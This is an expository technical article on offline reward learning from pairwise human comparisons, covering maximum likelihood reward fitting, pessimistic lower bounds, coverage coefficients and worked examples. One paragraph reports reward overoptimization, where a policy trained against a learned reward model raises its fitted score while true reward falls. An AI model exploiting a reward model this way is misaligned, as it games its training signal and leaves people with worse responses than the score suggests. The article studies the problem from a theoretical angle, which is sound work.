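# Offline reward learning with pessimism: coverage conditions and provable guarantees

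## Learning a reward from fixed data and then optimizing it

Offline reward learning uses a fixed record of human judgments to choose how a system should act. People compare options in pairs or show by example what they want. A statistical procedure then fits a reward function to the record. This function assigns each option a number, and a second procedure searches for the behavior with the highest reward under it. The method is called "offline" because the learner cannot add to the record once it is complete.

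The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Developers train a language model on text, collect human rankings of its responses, fit a reward model to the rankings, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. The offline version uses a fixed set of rankings, whereas some other versions collect new ones as the language model changes. The main theoretical question is when the final policy (the rule that picks a response to each prompt) is provably close to the best one. A reward function can fit the data as well as any other and still lead to a poor policy. The standard remedy is pessimism, or judging each policy by the least favourable reward function that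 is still consistent with the data.

### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response A is correct and clear, B is correct but dull, and C is fluent but wrong. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, but the learner sees only which responses people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that a person prefers one response to another with probability sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the first response's reward minus the second's. Under this model, people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, B to C also 73 percent, and A to C 88 percent.

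Suppose labelers compared A with B 400 times, and A won 292 times. They compared C with B only four times, and by bad luck C won three. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, and here it reproduces both win rates exactly. With B's reward fixed at 0, the estimated reward for A is log(292/108) = 0.995, which is almost right. The estimate for C is log(3/1) = 1.099, which is too high by more than 2. The greedy policy, which maximizes the estimate as if it were exact, therefore answers with C, whose true reward is 2 units lower than A's.

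C wins at least three of four comparisons against B by luck about 6 percent of the time, and a million more comparisons of A with B would not change that figure.

### The general problem

In general, a state s (a prompt) comes from a fixed distribution, and the learner must pick an action a (a response). The dataset holds n records, each with a state, two actions and the winner. The MLE is the function r, within a class the analyst has chosen, that maximizes the sum over records of

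log sigmoid( r(s, winner) − r(s, loser) ).

This is the cross-entropy objective that developers already use to train reward models. When labelers rank several responses, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT, developers can split each ranking into pairs and use the same objective.

In a contextual bandit, an agent makes one decision per state, and its action earns a reward without influencing which state comes next. Answering a prompt is a contextual bandit problem if the whole response counts as one action. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent makes H decisions in a row, where H is the horizon, and each action affects the probabilities of the next state. Examples include a robot crossing a room and a tutor in a ten-turn conversation. The objective in an MDP is the total reward over the H steps, and when H = 1 the MDP reduces to a contextual bandit.

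J(π) is the expected true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) is its expected reward under the fitted reward function. We judge the learner's final policy, π̂, against a comparator policy π. The suboptimality of π̂ relative to π is J(π) − J(π̂). The comparator is often the optimal policy, but some of the more useful guarantees use a lesser one.

This measure is stricter than predictive accuracy. In the sky example, 400 of the 404 comparisons involved A and B. On a held-out test of fresh comparisons in the same proportions, the fitted function would score close to the best possible, yet its greedy policy would still answer with C.

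### Where the loss comes from

Adding and subtracting the fitted values Ĵ(π) and Ĵ(π̂) splits the suboptimality into three parts:

J(π) − J(π̂) = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the error on the comparator, or how much the fitted function undervalues the policy we want to match. The second is the optimization term, which is never positive because π̂ has the highest fitted value of any available policy. The third is the error on the learned policy, or how much the fitted function overvalues π̂. In the sky example, with A as the comparator, the three terms are 0.005, −0.104 and 2.099. They sum to 2, and nearly all of that is error on the learned policy.

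The same identity holds over H steps if the learner knows how actions change the state, since J is then just an expected total. For the harder case in which the learner must estimate the transitions too, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a step-by-step version. Let Q̂(s, a) be the estimated reward from taking action a in state s and following π̂ afterwards, and let V̂(s′) be the estimated value of the next state. The error of a single step is

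ι(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V̂(s′)] − Q̂(s, a).

The error on the comparator is the sum of ι along the comparator's trajectories, and the error on the learned policy is minus the sum of ι along the trajectories of π̂. The remaining term is the optimization term, which is again never positive for a greedy policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the counterpart for discounted problems.

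Both error terms measure how wrong the estimate is about one policy, but they behave very differently statistically. The comparator does not depend on the data, so its error averages out to zero if the estimate of each action is right on average. The learner picks its policy for its high estimate, so its choice depends on the estimation errors and favors overestimates. Jin and colleagues call the result spurious correlation. For example, if 100 actions all have true reward 0 and each is tried once with normally distributed noise of variance 1, every estimate is right on average, but the largest of the hundred averages about 2.5.

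In that example the overestimate does no harm, because every action is equally good. It does harm when an overrated action displaces a better one, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a nearly minimal example in which the learner observes noisy rewards directly. One action has true reward 1 and appears N − 1 times in the data; another has true reward 0 and appears once. They prove that choosing the action with the higher average reward has an expected loss of at least 0.075 for every N ≥ 2. The exact loss is about 0.24 at N = 2 and falls toward 0.16 as N grows. Even for large N, the greedy choice is wrong about one time in six, because the bad action's average rests on a single observation, which noise can push above the best action's average.

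Jiang and Xie point out that a guarantee for a greedy method requires data that represent the learned policy well, but the learned policy depends on the noise. Analysts therefore assume that the data represent every policy the method might output, which is a strong assumption when someone else collected the data.

Something similar happens in practice. Zhu and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2022), who observed that as a policy is trained against a learned reward model, the true reward first rises and then falls. This is known as reward overoptimization. A natural explanation, based on the split, is that a higher fitted reward mostly reflects better responses early in training and increasingly reflects overestimation later. Sampling noise may not be the whole cause, since a reward class too crude to express what people want could produce the same curve. The observation prompted Zhu and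 colleagues to ask how much true reward a policy can lose when it maximizes the most likely reward function.

### Choosing by a lower bound

Suppose the learner can compute, for every policy, a number L(π) that with high probability is no larger than J(π). Let π̂ now be the policy with the highest L, and compare it with any policy π at all. Then

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π), and so J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π).

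The left-hand inequality holds because L is a lower bound, and the next holds because π̂ maximizes L. These two steps are the full argument for pessimism. When L replaces Ĵ in the split, the error on the learned policy cannot be positive, so only the error on the comparator remains. The data can represent the policies that the learner rejects arbitrarily badly, as long as their lower bounds are valid.

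In the sky example, a standard 95 percent interval for A's win rate over B starts at about 0.68, which corresponds to a reward of 0.77. The interval for C's win rate over B, based on only four comparisons, starts at about 0.19, or a reward of −1.42, so the pessimistic choice is A. The argument also limits the loss relative to A to 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, if the bounds hold.

A common way to build L is to subtract from each estimate a penalty at least as large as its likely error. If the estimate is off by at most Γ(π) in either direction, then L(π) = Ĵ(π) − Γ(π) is a valid lower bound, and the suboptimality is at most 2Γ(π), twice the comparator's own penalty. Jin and colleagues prove this for MDPs, with the penalties summed along the comparator's trajectory. For observed rewards with unit noise, Chen and colleagues use the penalty √(2 log(4A/δ)/N), where A is the number of actions, N is the number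 of times the action appears, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. In their two-action example, with 1,000 observations of the good action, one of the bad action, and δ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.09 for the good action and 2.96 for the bad one. The single reward observed for the bad action would have to be at least about 3.9 for the learner to choose it, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10,000.

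If the data contain little information about the comparator, J(π) − L(π) is large and the guarantee is weak. Jin and colleagues show that this limitation is inherent to the problem when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, because no algorithm can then improve on their pessimistic one by more than factors of the dimension and the horizon. In the sky example, the pessimistic learner would have chosen A even if C had been the best response, because four comparisons were too few to show that C was better. But the comparator doesn't have to be the best action. As Jiang and Xie point out, when the best action has a wide interval, the same argument still guarantees a result nearly as good as that of any decent action with a narrow one.

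The lower-bound rule is not always the best choice. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied the case in which the people or programs that generated the data chose the best action more than half the time. With a single state, the error from copying the most frequent action shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset, while the guaranteed error bound for the lower-bound rule shrinks only as the inverse square root of that size. They also prove that with a single state the lower-bound rule cannot be optimal for every mix of data unless the learner knows something about the mix. But in a contextual bandit with two or more states, they find the rule optimal across the whole range of mixes, up to logarithmic factors.

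### From observed rewards to comparisons

The idea of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where each record shows the reward an action earned. By 2020 practitioners there had several conservative methods. Some trained a pessimistic model of the environment, some lowered the estimated value of actions missing from the data, and some kept the new policy close to the one that had generated the data. The theory was less developed, and proofs mostly assumed data that represented everything well. Jin and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their method subtracts the bonus that online learners add to encourage exploration, because an offline learner cannot try uncertain actions. Rashidinejad and colleagues then worked out how the loss depends on the make-up of the dataset for bandits with one state, contextual bandits and MDPs. In 2023, two of them, Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao,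 worked with Michael Jordan to extend the argument to data from human comparisons. They used a four-action example to show that greedy use of the MLE can fail at every sample size where a pessimistic version succeeds.

Unlike observed rewards, comparisons do not determine the level of the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people's choices depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. The shift does not change which response a greedy policy picks, because it moves all responses to a prompt together. It does not change the policy's suboptimality either, because that is a difference in expected reward.

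Pessimism is not indifferent. Let the confidence set contain every reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the MLE, and define L(π) as the lowest expected reward that any function in the set assigns to π. If the set contains one function, it also contains the same function minus a million. The lowest value of every policy is then minus infinity, and L cannot rank anything. The remedy is to measure each policy against a fixed baseline policy μ. Writing J(π; r) for the expected reward of π under the function r, define

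L(π) = the minimum, over r in the confidence set, of J(π; r) − J(μ; r).

Shifts in the reward now cancel in the difference. Chen and colleagues call J(π; r) − J(μ; r), optionally with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy, a calibrated value. The argument for pessimism still holds when J(π) − J(μ) replaces J(π), and the remaining error is the error in the estimated gap between the comparator and the baseline. Fixing B at 0 in the sky example was also a choice of baseline.

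Zhu and colleagues illustrate the point with two responses whose rewards are θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁, where both weights are unknown. Comparisons between the two responses give information only about θ₂, the difference between their rewards. With enough comparisons, a lower bound on this difference becomes tight, but a lower bound on the first reward, θ₁ + θ₂, stays loose however many comparisons the labelers make.

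The choice of baseline can change which policy pessimism selects and how strong the guarantee is, though it does not change the true ranking of policies. If the learner can choose the baseline itself, then with high probability its policy is at least as good as the baseline, because L(μ) is exactly zero. The guarantee against better comparators depends on how well the comparisons in the data connect them to μ, directly or through a chain of other responses. As a rule of thumb for linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector (the list of numbers that describes a response) that appears most often in the data as the baseline.

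## How coverage is measured

Under pessimism, the only error left to control is the error on the comparator. Its size depends on how much of the data covers the responses the comparator would give. A coverage coefficient measures this by bounding how much larger an estimation error can be under the comparator than on the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results from 2018 to 2025 and observes that in nearly all of them coverage multiplies the number of samples needed, so a comparator with twice the coefficient needs about twice the data if nothing else changes.

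Theorists measure coverage with several coefficients. The strict ones require no assumptions about the reward function, but they are small for few datasets. The lenient ones are small for more datasets because they rely on assumptions about the form of the reward function.

### Density ratios

Let π_ref be the reference policy that generated the responses in the data, and let π be the comparator. The density ratio π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) is how many times as often π gives response a to prompt s as π_ref does. Suppose π_ref gives a common, an uncommon and a rare response to a prompt, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the comparator always gives the uncommon response, the ratio for that response is 1/0.09 = 11.1. Among 1,000 responses sampled from π_ref for this prompt, about 1,000/11.1 = 90 are the uncommon one. When a comparator always gives the same response, dividing the sample size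 by the ratio gives the approximate number of times that response appears in the data.

The simplest form of single-policy concentrability is the largest ratio,

C_max(π) = max over s and a of π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s).

C_max(π) equals 1 when π is the reference policy itself. Rashidinejad and colleagues' version also accounts for prompt frequency, so a comparator has poor coverage if the prompts it will face are rare in the data. All-policy concentrability is the maximum of C_max(π) over all policies. If any policy is allowed, it equals one divided by the smallest probability π_ref gives to any response. This value is 100 in the example. Guarantees for greedy methods rely on the stronger condition that this maximum is bounded.

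The largest ratio is often stricter than the guarantee requires, because suboptimality is an average over prompts and responses. Write δ(s, a) for the true reward minus an estimate of it. The average error under the comparator is

E_π[δ] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) δ] ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) × √(E_ref[δ²]),

where E_ref averages over the responses of π_ref and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The last factor is the typical error on the data. The factor before it, once squared, equals E_π[π/π_ref], the average ratio over the responses that the comparator gives. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, note that their guarantee holds with the square root of this quantity as its coefficient.

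The average ratio also equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²], as expanding the square shows. An even mix of the common and uncommon responses has ratios of 0.56 and 5.6, so its largest ratio is 5.6 but its average is 3.1.

With many prompts the gap can be much wider. Suppose a comparator copies π_ref on 99 percent of prompts, and on the remaining 1 percent always gives a response that π_ref gives once in a thousand times. Its largest ratio is 1,000, but its average ratio is only 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11.

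Both numbers are large for language models. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half under π_ref, has a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a policy that always wrote it would have a ratio above 10³⁰. A comparator can have a small ratio only if it spreads its probability over many responses, roughly as π_ref does. Some language-model objectives therefore require coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of π_ref. In multi-step problems, the ratio also depends on whether it compares whole trajectories or single steps.

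### Subtracting a reference point

The calculation above works for observed rewards but not for comparisons, which do not determine the level of the reward. An estimate that is too low by the same constant everywhere has no error on the comparison data, so no finite coefficient can bound its error on a policy's reward, even when the comparator is π_ref. Coverage coefficients for comparisons therefore need a baseline, as the pessimistic lower bound does.

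The example from Zhu and colleagues with rewards θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ shows the size of the effect. The two feature vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and their difference is (0, 1). The data covariance matrix Σ, which averages the outer product of each feature difference with itself, has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. It has no inverse, so Zhu and colleagues add a small number λ to the diagonal. Without a reference point, the coefficient for the response with features (1, 1) is

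√(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)),

or about 10 for λ = 0.01 and about 100 for λ = 0.0001. One of the choices of λ that they recommend shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which makes the coefficient grow like √n and cancels the benefit of more data. If the learner subtracts (1, 0) first, the coefficient becomes 1/√(1 + λ), which is at most 1.

A baseline policy can serve the same purpose as a baseline response. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses centring, which subtracts from each reward the average reward of π_ref's responses to the same prompt. Centring preserves the reward gap between any two responses to that prompt and removes every term that depends on the prompt alone. The paper studies numerical ratings, where the learner can fit either the ratings or their differences, a choice that comparison data doesn't allow. For linear rewards, neither option is always better, because fitting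 differences removes the bias from prompt-level offsets but can increase the variance.

Centring also links comparisons to the chi-squared divergence. Suppose π_ref generates both responses in each pair independently and also serves as the baseline. The mean squared error on a comparison is then twice the variance of δ among responses to the same prompt. The error in the comparator's advantage over the baseline is

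E_π[δ] − E_ref[δ] = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)(δ − δ̄)],

where δ̄ is the average of δ over π_ref's responses to that prompt. Cauchy–Schwarz now bounds this error by √(χ²/2) times the root-mean-square error on comparisons, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref. For the policy that always gives the uncommon response, χ²/2 is 5.1. For π_ref it is zero, since nobody needs data to know that a policy is exactly as good as itself.

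### Assuming a linear reward

A reward is linear if it equals θ·φ(s, a), where φ is a known feature vector and θ a vector of unknown weights. The relevant coefficient is then

C_lin(π) = √(mᵀ Σ⁻¹ m), with m = E[φ(s, π(s))] − v.

Here m is the comparator's average feature vector minus a reference vector v, and Σ is the covariance of feature differences in the data. The coefficient is small if the compared responses often differ in the direction of m. It multiplies the error directly, whereas the density ratios appear under a square root, so the density ratios are comparable to its square.

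In the sky example, each response can have its own feature. Of the 404 comparisons, 400 are between A and B and 4 are between B and C. The squared coefficient is therefore 404/400 = 1.01 for A relative to B and 404/4 = 101 for C relative to B. Labelers never compared A with C, so the squared coefficient for that pair is the sum along the chain through B, about 102. Dividing 404 by these figures gives effective sample sizes of 400, 4 and just under 4. If no chain of comparisons connects two responses, their coefficient is infinite.

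Shared features can extend coverage to responses that are missing from the data. Suppose the common, uncommon and rare responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and π_ref produces them with probabilities 0.91, 0.09 and 0. The density ratio of the rare response is infinite. But comparisons between the other two identify the feature's weight, and the squared linear coefficient for always giving the rare response is 22. This extrapolation assumes that reward is linear in the feature. If the feature's effect levels off after 1, the extrapolation is wrong, and no comparison in the dataset could show the error.

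Bounding the linear coefficient is also a weaker condition than it might seem, because only the comparator's average feature vector enters m. Jiang and Xie contrast it with a stricter version that requires the data to cover every feature direction the comparator uses. Covering the average is enough to estimate a policy's overall reward, since errors on different responses can cancel, but it does not ensure accurate estimates for individual responses. A still stronger assumption is a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which means the data vary in every feature direction. This assumption covers all policies at once and is the linear counterpart of all-policy concentrability.

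### Comparing errors within a reward class

Many reward classes are not linear. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define coverage by the errors themselves. Their definition is for trajectories, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives the version for one prompt and one response. Let r* be the true reward and r any function in the class. With baseline μ, the coefficient is the largest value over r of

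( E_π[r* − r] − E_μ[r* − r] ) / √( E_data[ ((r* − r)(s, a) − (r* − r)(s, a′))² ] ),

or zero if that value is negative. The numerator measures how far r undervalues the comparator relative to the baseline. The denominator is the typical error of r on the pairs (a, a′) in the data. Overvaluing the comparator adds nothing, because a pessimistic learner loses only when it undervalues the comparator.

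The coefficient is large only if some function in the class fits the comparisons well but badly undervalues the comparator, and a small class may contain no such function. Suppose the common, uncommon and rare responses again have probabilities 0.91, 0.09 and 0, and the analyst knows that their rewards are either 0, 1 and 2 (the truth) or 1, 0 and 0. The false candidate ranks the common response above the uncommon one, so comparisons between those two provide evidence against it. With π_ref as the baseline, the squared coefficient for the policy that always gives the rare response is 12, even though the dataset never contains that response.

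Zhan and colleagues prove that their coefficient is at most the linear coefficient when the reward class is linear and both use the same data average. They also show that the square of their coefficient is at most the largest density ratio if the baseline is the policy that generated one side of each pair. For independent pairs from π_ref, the calculation with centred errors gives a tighter bound on this square, χ²/2, which an unrestricted class attains. From strictest to weakest, the coverage measures are therefore all-policy concentrability, the comparator's largest density ratio, its average density ratio, the squared linear coefficient and the squared reward-class coefficient. The linear coefficient belongs in this order only when the reward is linear.

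The table uses the original probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 again, with π_ref as the baseline. The "any reward" column gives the squared reward-class coefficient for an unrestricted class, and the last column gives the squared linear coefficient for the single feature with values 0, 1 and 2.

| Comparator | Largest ratio | Average ratio | Any reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always common | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
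| Even mix of common and uncommon | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Always uncommon | 11.1 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Always rare | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 15.1 |

### Why no method can do without coverage

No algorithm can remove the need for coverage. Zhan and colleagues show this with two problems that produce nearly the same data, and their argument works even for a single step. Each problem has one prompt with two responses, safe and risky. The safe response has reward 1/2 in both problems, while the risky response has reward 1/2 + x in one and 1/2 − x in the other.

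A policy that gives the risky response with probability p loses (1 − p)x relative to the best policy when the risky response is good, and px when it is bad. These losses add up to x for every p, so at least one is x/2 or more. If the dataset never contains the risky response, the data have the same distribution in both problems, so p cannot depend on which problem the learner faces. Setting x = 1/2 gives an expected loss of at least 1/4 in one of them, however many comparisons the labelers make. A learner that always gives the safe response loses nothing when the risky response is bad, but it loses 1/2 when the risky response is good, in which case the data do not cover the optimal policy.

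Suppose the risky response makes up a share 1/C of the data, with C at least 2. At most a fraction 2/C of the comparisons are between the two responses, and for small x the win rates in the two problems differ by about x/2. With n comparisons, no method can reliably tell the problems apart if x is much smaller than √(C/n). Zhan and colleagues conclude that every method has an expected loss of at least a constant times √(C/n) in one of the two problems when n is large compared with C. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for observed rewards, so the dependence on coverage does not come from using comparisons.

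Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear rewards. If the number of features d exceeds 6 and n is large enough, no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times Λ√(d/n) across all problems whose linear coefficient, without a reference point, is at most Λ.

These proofs need a reward class that contains the reward functions of both problems. They fail if the analyst can exclude one of the problems in advance, or if shared features let other comparisons rule it out. This is why the weaker coefficients can be finite for a response with an infinite density ratio. However, the guarantee then depends on realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true reward.

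### Any covered comparator will do

Because the pessimistic bound holds for every comparator at once, poor coverage of the optimal policy weakens the guarantee without voiding it. If B(π) is the bound on suboptimality relative to π, then the loss relative to the optimal policy π* satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ the minimum over π of [ J(π*) − J(π) + B(π) ].

The best comparator in this formula balances high reward against good coverage, and the learner does not need to know which policy it is.

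Suppose the common, uncommon and rare responses have true rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and that B(π) = 2√(C/n), where C is the largest ratio. With n = 1,000 comparisons, the optimal policy, which always gives the rare response, has C = 100 and B = 0.63. Always giving the uncommon response falls 0.2 short of the optimum but has C = 11.1 and B = 0.21. Using this second policy as the comparator shows that the learned policy loses at most 0.41, a tighter bound than the 0.63 from the optimal policy. With 100,000 comparisons, the optimal policy gives the tighter bound, 0.06 compared with 0.22.

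If the rare response never appears in the data and the reward class is unrestricted, only the uncommon response gives a useful bound. With more data, this bound on the loss falls toward 0.2 but not below it. By the lower-bound argument, some floor must remain because one cannot tell from the data that the rare response is better.

### Which coefficients a learner can compute

In one-step problems, a developer can often calculate density ratios. If the responses came from a language model whose probabilities are available, the developer can compute the ratio for any response by division, and averaging the ratios over samples from the comparator estimates the average ratio. This estimate can be far too low if the sample lacks a few responses with enormous ratios. The largest ratio is harder to estimate because it is a maximum over all responses, including those not sampled. If people or an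 unknown mix of models wrote the responses, the developer must first estimate π_ref.

The linear coefficient depends only on the features of the compared responses and of the comparator's responses, not on the labels, so a developer could calculate it before paying anyone to make a comparison. Steier recommends estimating such quantities before deployment, including density ratios and ridge leverage scores, which are the squared linear coefficients of individual feature vectors with λ added. If coverage is poor, Steier advises delaying deployment until more data are available.

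The reward-class coefficient cannot be calculated directly because its definition contains the true reward, r*. Replacing r* with the worst function in the class gives an upper bound, but computing it requires a search over pairs of functions, which is rarely practical for neural networks. The bounds that can be computed in practice are χ²/2 for suitable pairs and, if the reward is linear, the linear coefficient.

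Single-policy coefficients cannot be measured when the comparator is the optimal policy, because identifying that policy requires knowing the true reward. A developer can still measure the coverage of a specific policy, such as an existing model or a fine-tuned candidate.

A pessimistic algorithm does not need the coefficient as an input. Jiang and Xie point out that an algorithm that subtracts an error bound containing the coefficient must know it for every policy, which is generally impossible in multi-step problems. An algorithm that minimizes over a confidence set avoids this requirement. If the data contain little information about a policy, the functions in the set give it widely different values, so its lower bound falls automatically.

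## Why the most likely reward can produce a bad policy

Suppose a dataset holds one good response to a prompt and 20 poor ones. Labelers compared each poor response with the good one once, and the good response wins each comparison with probability 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2. The good response wins all 20 comparisons with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. In the other 88 percent of datasets, at least one poor response wins its only comparison. The MLE then assigns that response a higher reward than the good one, by as much as the reward class allows, and the greedy policy picks it.

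On average 18 of the 20 labels are right, but the greedy policy takes a maximum over many estimates that each rest on one label. With 44 poor responses instead of 20, the chance that at least one beats the good response is 99 percent. Repeated comparisons reduce this chance. If labelers compare each of the 20 poor responses with the good one three times, the chance that some poor response wins a majority is 43 percent. With five comparisons each it is 16 percent, and with eleven it is 0.6 percent. A learner that chose by lower bounds would keep the good response even with one comparison each, as in the sky example.

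### When the best action dominates the data

Having the good response in every comparison does not help the greedy policy in this example. Rashidinejad and colleagues had already proved the same for observed rewards. In their construction, N records are spread over N³ actions, and the best action accounts for about 91 percent of the records. With one choice of scale, the best action always gives a reward of 0.8, while every other action gives 0.84 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.42.

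With N = 500 there are 125 million actions. About 45 records fall on poor actions, and with probability at least 0.998 no poor action appears twice. Any poor action whose single recorded reward is 0.84 has a higher observed average than the best action. The proof needs only 20 records of poor actions, and the chance that all 20 are zero is about one in a million. After allowing for the other ways the argument could fail, Rashidinejad and colleagues find that the greedy choice is wrong in at least 98 percent of datasets, and each wrong choice lowers the expected reward by 0.38. In the two-action example from Chen and colleagues, which has a single rare action, the greedy learner is wrong only about one time in six.

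The lower-bound rule also avoids the mistake here, because its penalty is about 3.6 for an action seen once but only 0.17 for the best action.

Language models face a problem similar to one with 125 million actions. The possible responses to a prompt far outnumber the records in any dataset, and most responses in a dataset appear only once.

### Four actions are enough

Zhu and colleagues produced this failure with one prompt, four actions and a linear reward, so it does not require many rare actions. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The learner is given the features and the constraints that the weights sum to zero and their squares sum to at most 4. The third feature is zero for every action, so only the first two weights affect the rewards.

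| Action | Features | Reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | θ₁ + θ₂ | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | θ₁ | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | θ₂ | 0.1 |

Action 4 has the highest reward, action 3 is nearly as good, and actions 1 and 2 have rewards about 1 lower. Of the n comparisons in the dataset, n − 1 are between actions 1 and 2 and one is between actions 2 and 3, so labelers never see action 4.

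The outcomes of the n − 1 comparisons depend only on θ₂, and the outcome of the remaining one depends only on θ₁. Action 3 has the higher true reward in that comparison, but action 2 wins with probability sigmoid(−1) = 0.27. If action 2 wins, a larger θ₁ makes the data more probable, so the MLE increases θ₁ until the weights reach their limit. For large n the estimate is about (1.36, 0.10, −1.46), which gives actions 1 to 4 fitted rewards of 1.46, 1.36, 0 and 0.10. The greedy policy therefore picks action 1, whose true reward is 1 lower than that of the best action.

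Only the sign of the fitted θ₁ matters here. The fitted reward of action 1 exceeds that of action 4 by θ₁, and the fitted reward of action 2 exceeds that of action 3 by the same amount. If the fitted θ₁ is positive, the greedy policy therefore chooses action 1 or action 2, whatever the value of θ₂, and loses 1 or 1.1.

Zhu and colleagues give a longer proof, which also requires action 2 to win at least 45 percent of its comparisons with action 1. This has a probability of at least one half when n exceeds 500. The expected loss is then at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13, and their theorem states a loss of at least 0.1 for every n greater than 1. As written, their proof doesn't cover the smaller values of n, but the argument from the sign of θ₁ does. After an upset, the fitted θ₁ is positive unless action 1 also wins nearly all its comparisons with action 2. In that case the fitted θ₂ is large,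 and the limit on the weights forces θ₁ down. The chance of this is at most about 2 percent for any n. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every n greater than 1, and it approaches 0.27 as n grows.

### Why the unseen action counts as covered

The learner can be faulted for missing action 4, even though nobody compared it, because every comparison of actions 1 and 2 is also evidence about how much better action 4 is than action 3. Action 4 differs from action 3 by the feature vector (0, 1, 0), and action 1 differs from action 2 by the same vector.

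With action 3 as the baseline, the squared linear coefficient is n/(n − 1) for action 4 and about n for actions 1 and 2. (Zhu and colleagues give n/(n − 1) as the coefficient for action 4, but the coefficient is the square root of that. Both approach 1 as n grows.) If n = 1,000, the dataset is as informative about action 4 as 999 direct comparisons with action 3 would be, but only as informative about actions 1 and 2 as about one such comparison. A pessimistic learner with this baseline avoids actions 1 and 2, and its loss approaches zero as n grows.

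The poorly covered actions are thus the two that make up most of the dataset, so a rule that only avoided responses rare in the data would choose one of them. The data do not reliably link actions 1 and 2 to actions 3 and 4, because only one label connects the two pairs.

Like any coverage that comes from shared features, that of action 4 depends on the assumption that the reward is linear.

### A shrinking error and a constant loss

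The failure is compatible with a theorem that the MLE converges. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of features, the error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when measured in the data norm,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ = √( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) ).

This is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps over the pairs that labelers compared, so a pair that makes up a thousandth of the data gets a thousandth of the weight. In the four-action example the squared norm is

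(1/n)(θ̂₁ + 1)² + ((n − 1)/n)(θ̂₂ − 0.1)².

After an upset, the first weight is too high by 2.36 for any n. This error adds 5.6/n to the squared data norm, while ordinary sampling noise in θ₂ adds about 4/n. The data norm of the total error is therefore about 0.1 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.01 for 100,000, but the greedy policy loses 1 in both cases.

The coverage coefficient explains the discrepancy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error in an action's estimated advantage over the baseline is at most the action's linear coefficient times the data norm of the error. With 1,000 comparisons, this bound is about 0.1 for action 4 and 3.1 for action 1. With 100,000 comparisons, it falls to 0.01 for action 4 but stays at 3.1 for action 1, because action 1's coefficient grows like √n and cancels the decrease in the data norm.

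Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example, with n ranging from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each sample size. The error of the MLE in the data norm fell as n grew, but the greedy policy remained poor. The pessimistic policy was computed from the same estimate, and its loss fell toward zero. Because the simulation uses the theorem's example, it confirms the calculation but does not show how often real datasets resemble that example.

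### The rare comparison has to stay rare

In the theorem, the four actions and their rewards are the same for every n, but the sampling design changes with n. The comparison of actions 2 and 3 makes up a fraction 1/n of the data, so a larger dataset contains no more information about θ₁ than a smaller one.

The greedy policy recovers as the dataset grows if comparisons between actions 2 and 3 remain a fixed share of it. Suppose that share is one in a thousand. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons contains one of them, and action 2 wins it with probability 27 percent. With 11,000 comparisons there are eleven, and action 2 wins a majority of them with probability 5 percent. With 101,000 comparisons, that probability is below one in a million. More generally, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) state in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that for a finite set of actions and a fixed sampling distribution that connects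 them all, the MLE converges to the true rewards, so the loss of the greedy policy goes to zero.

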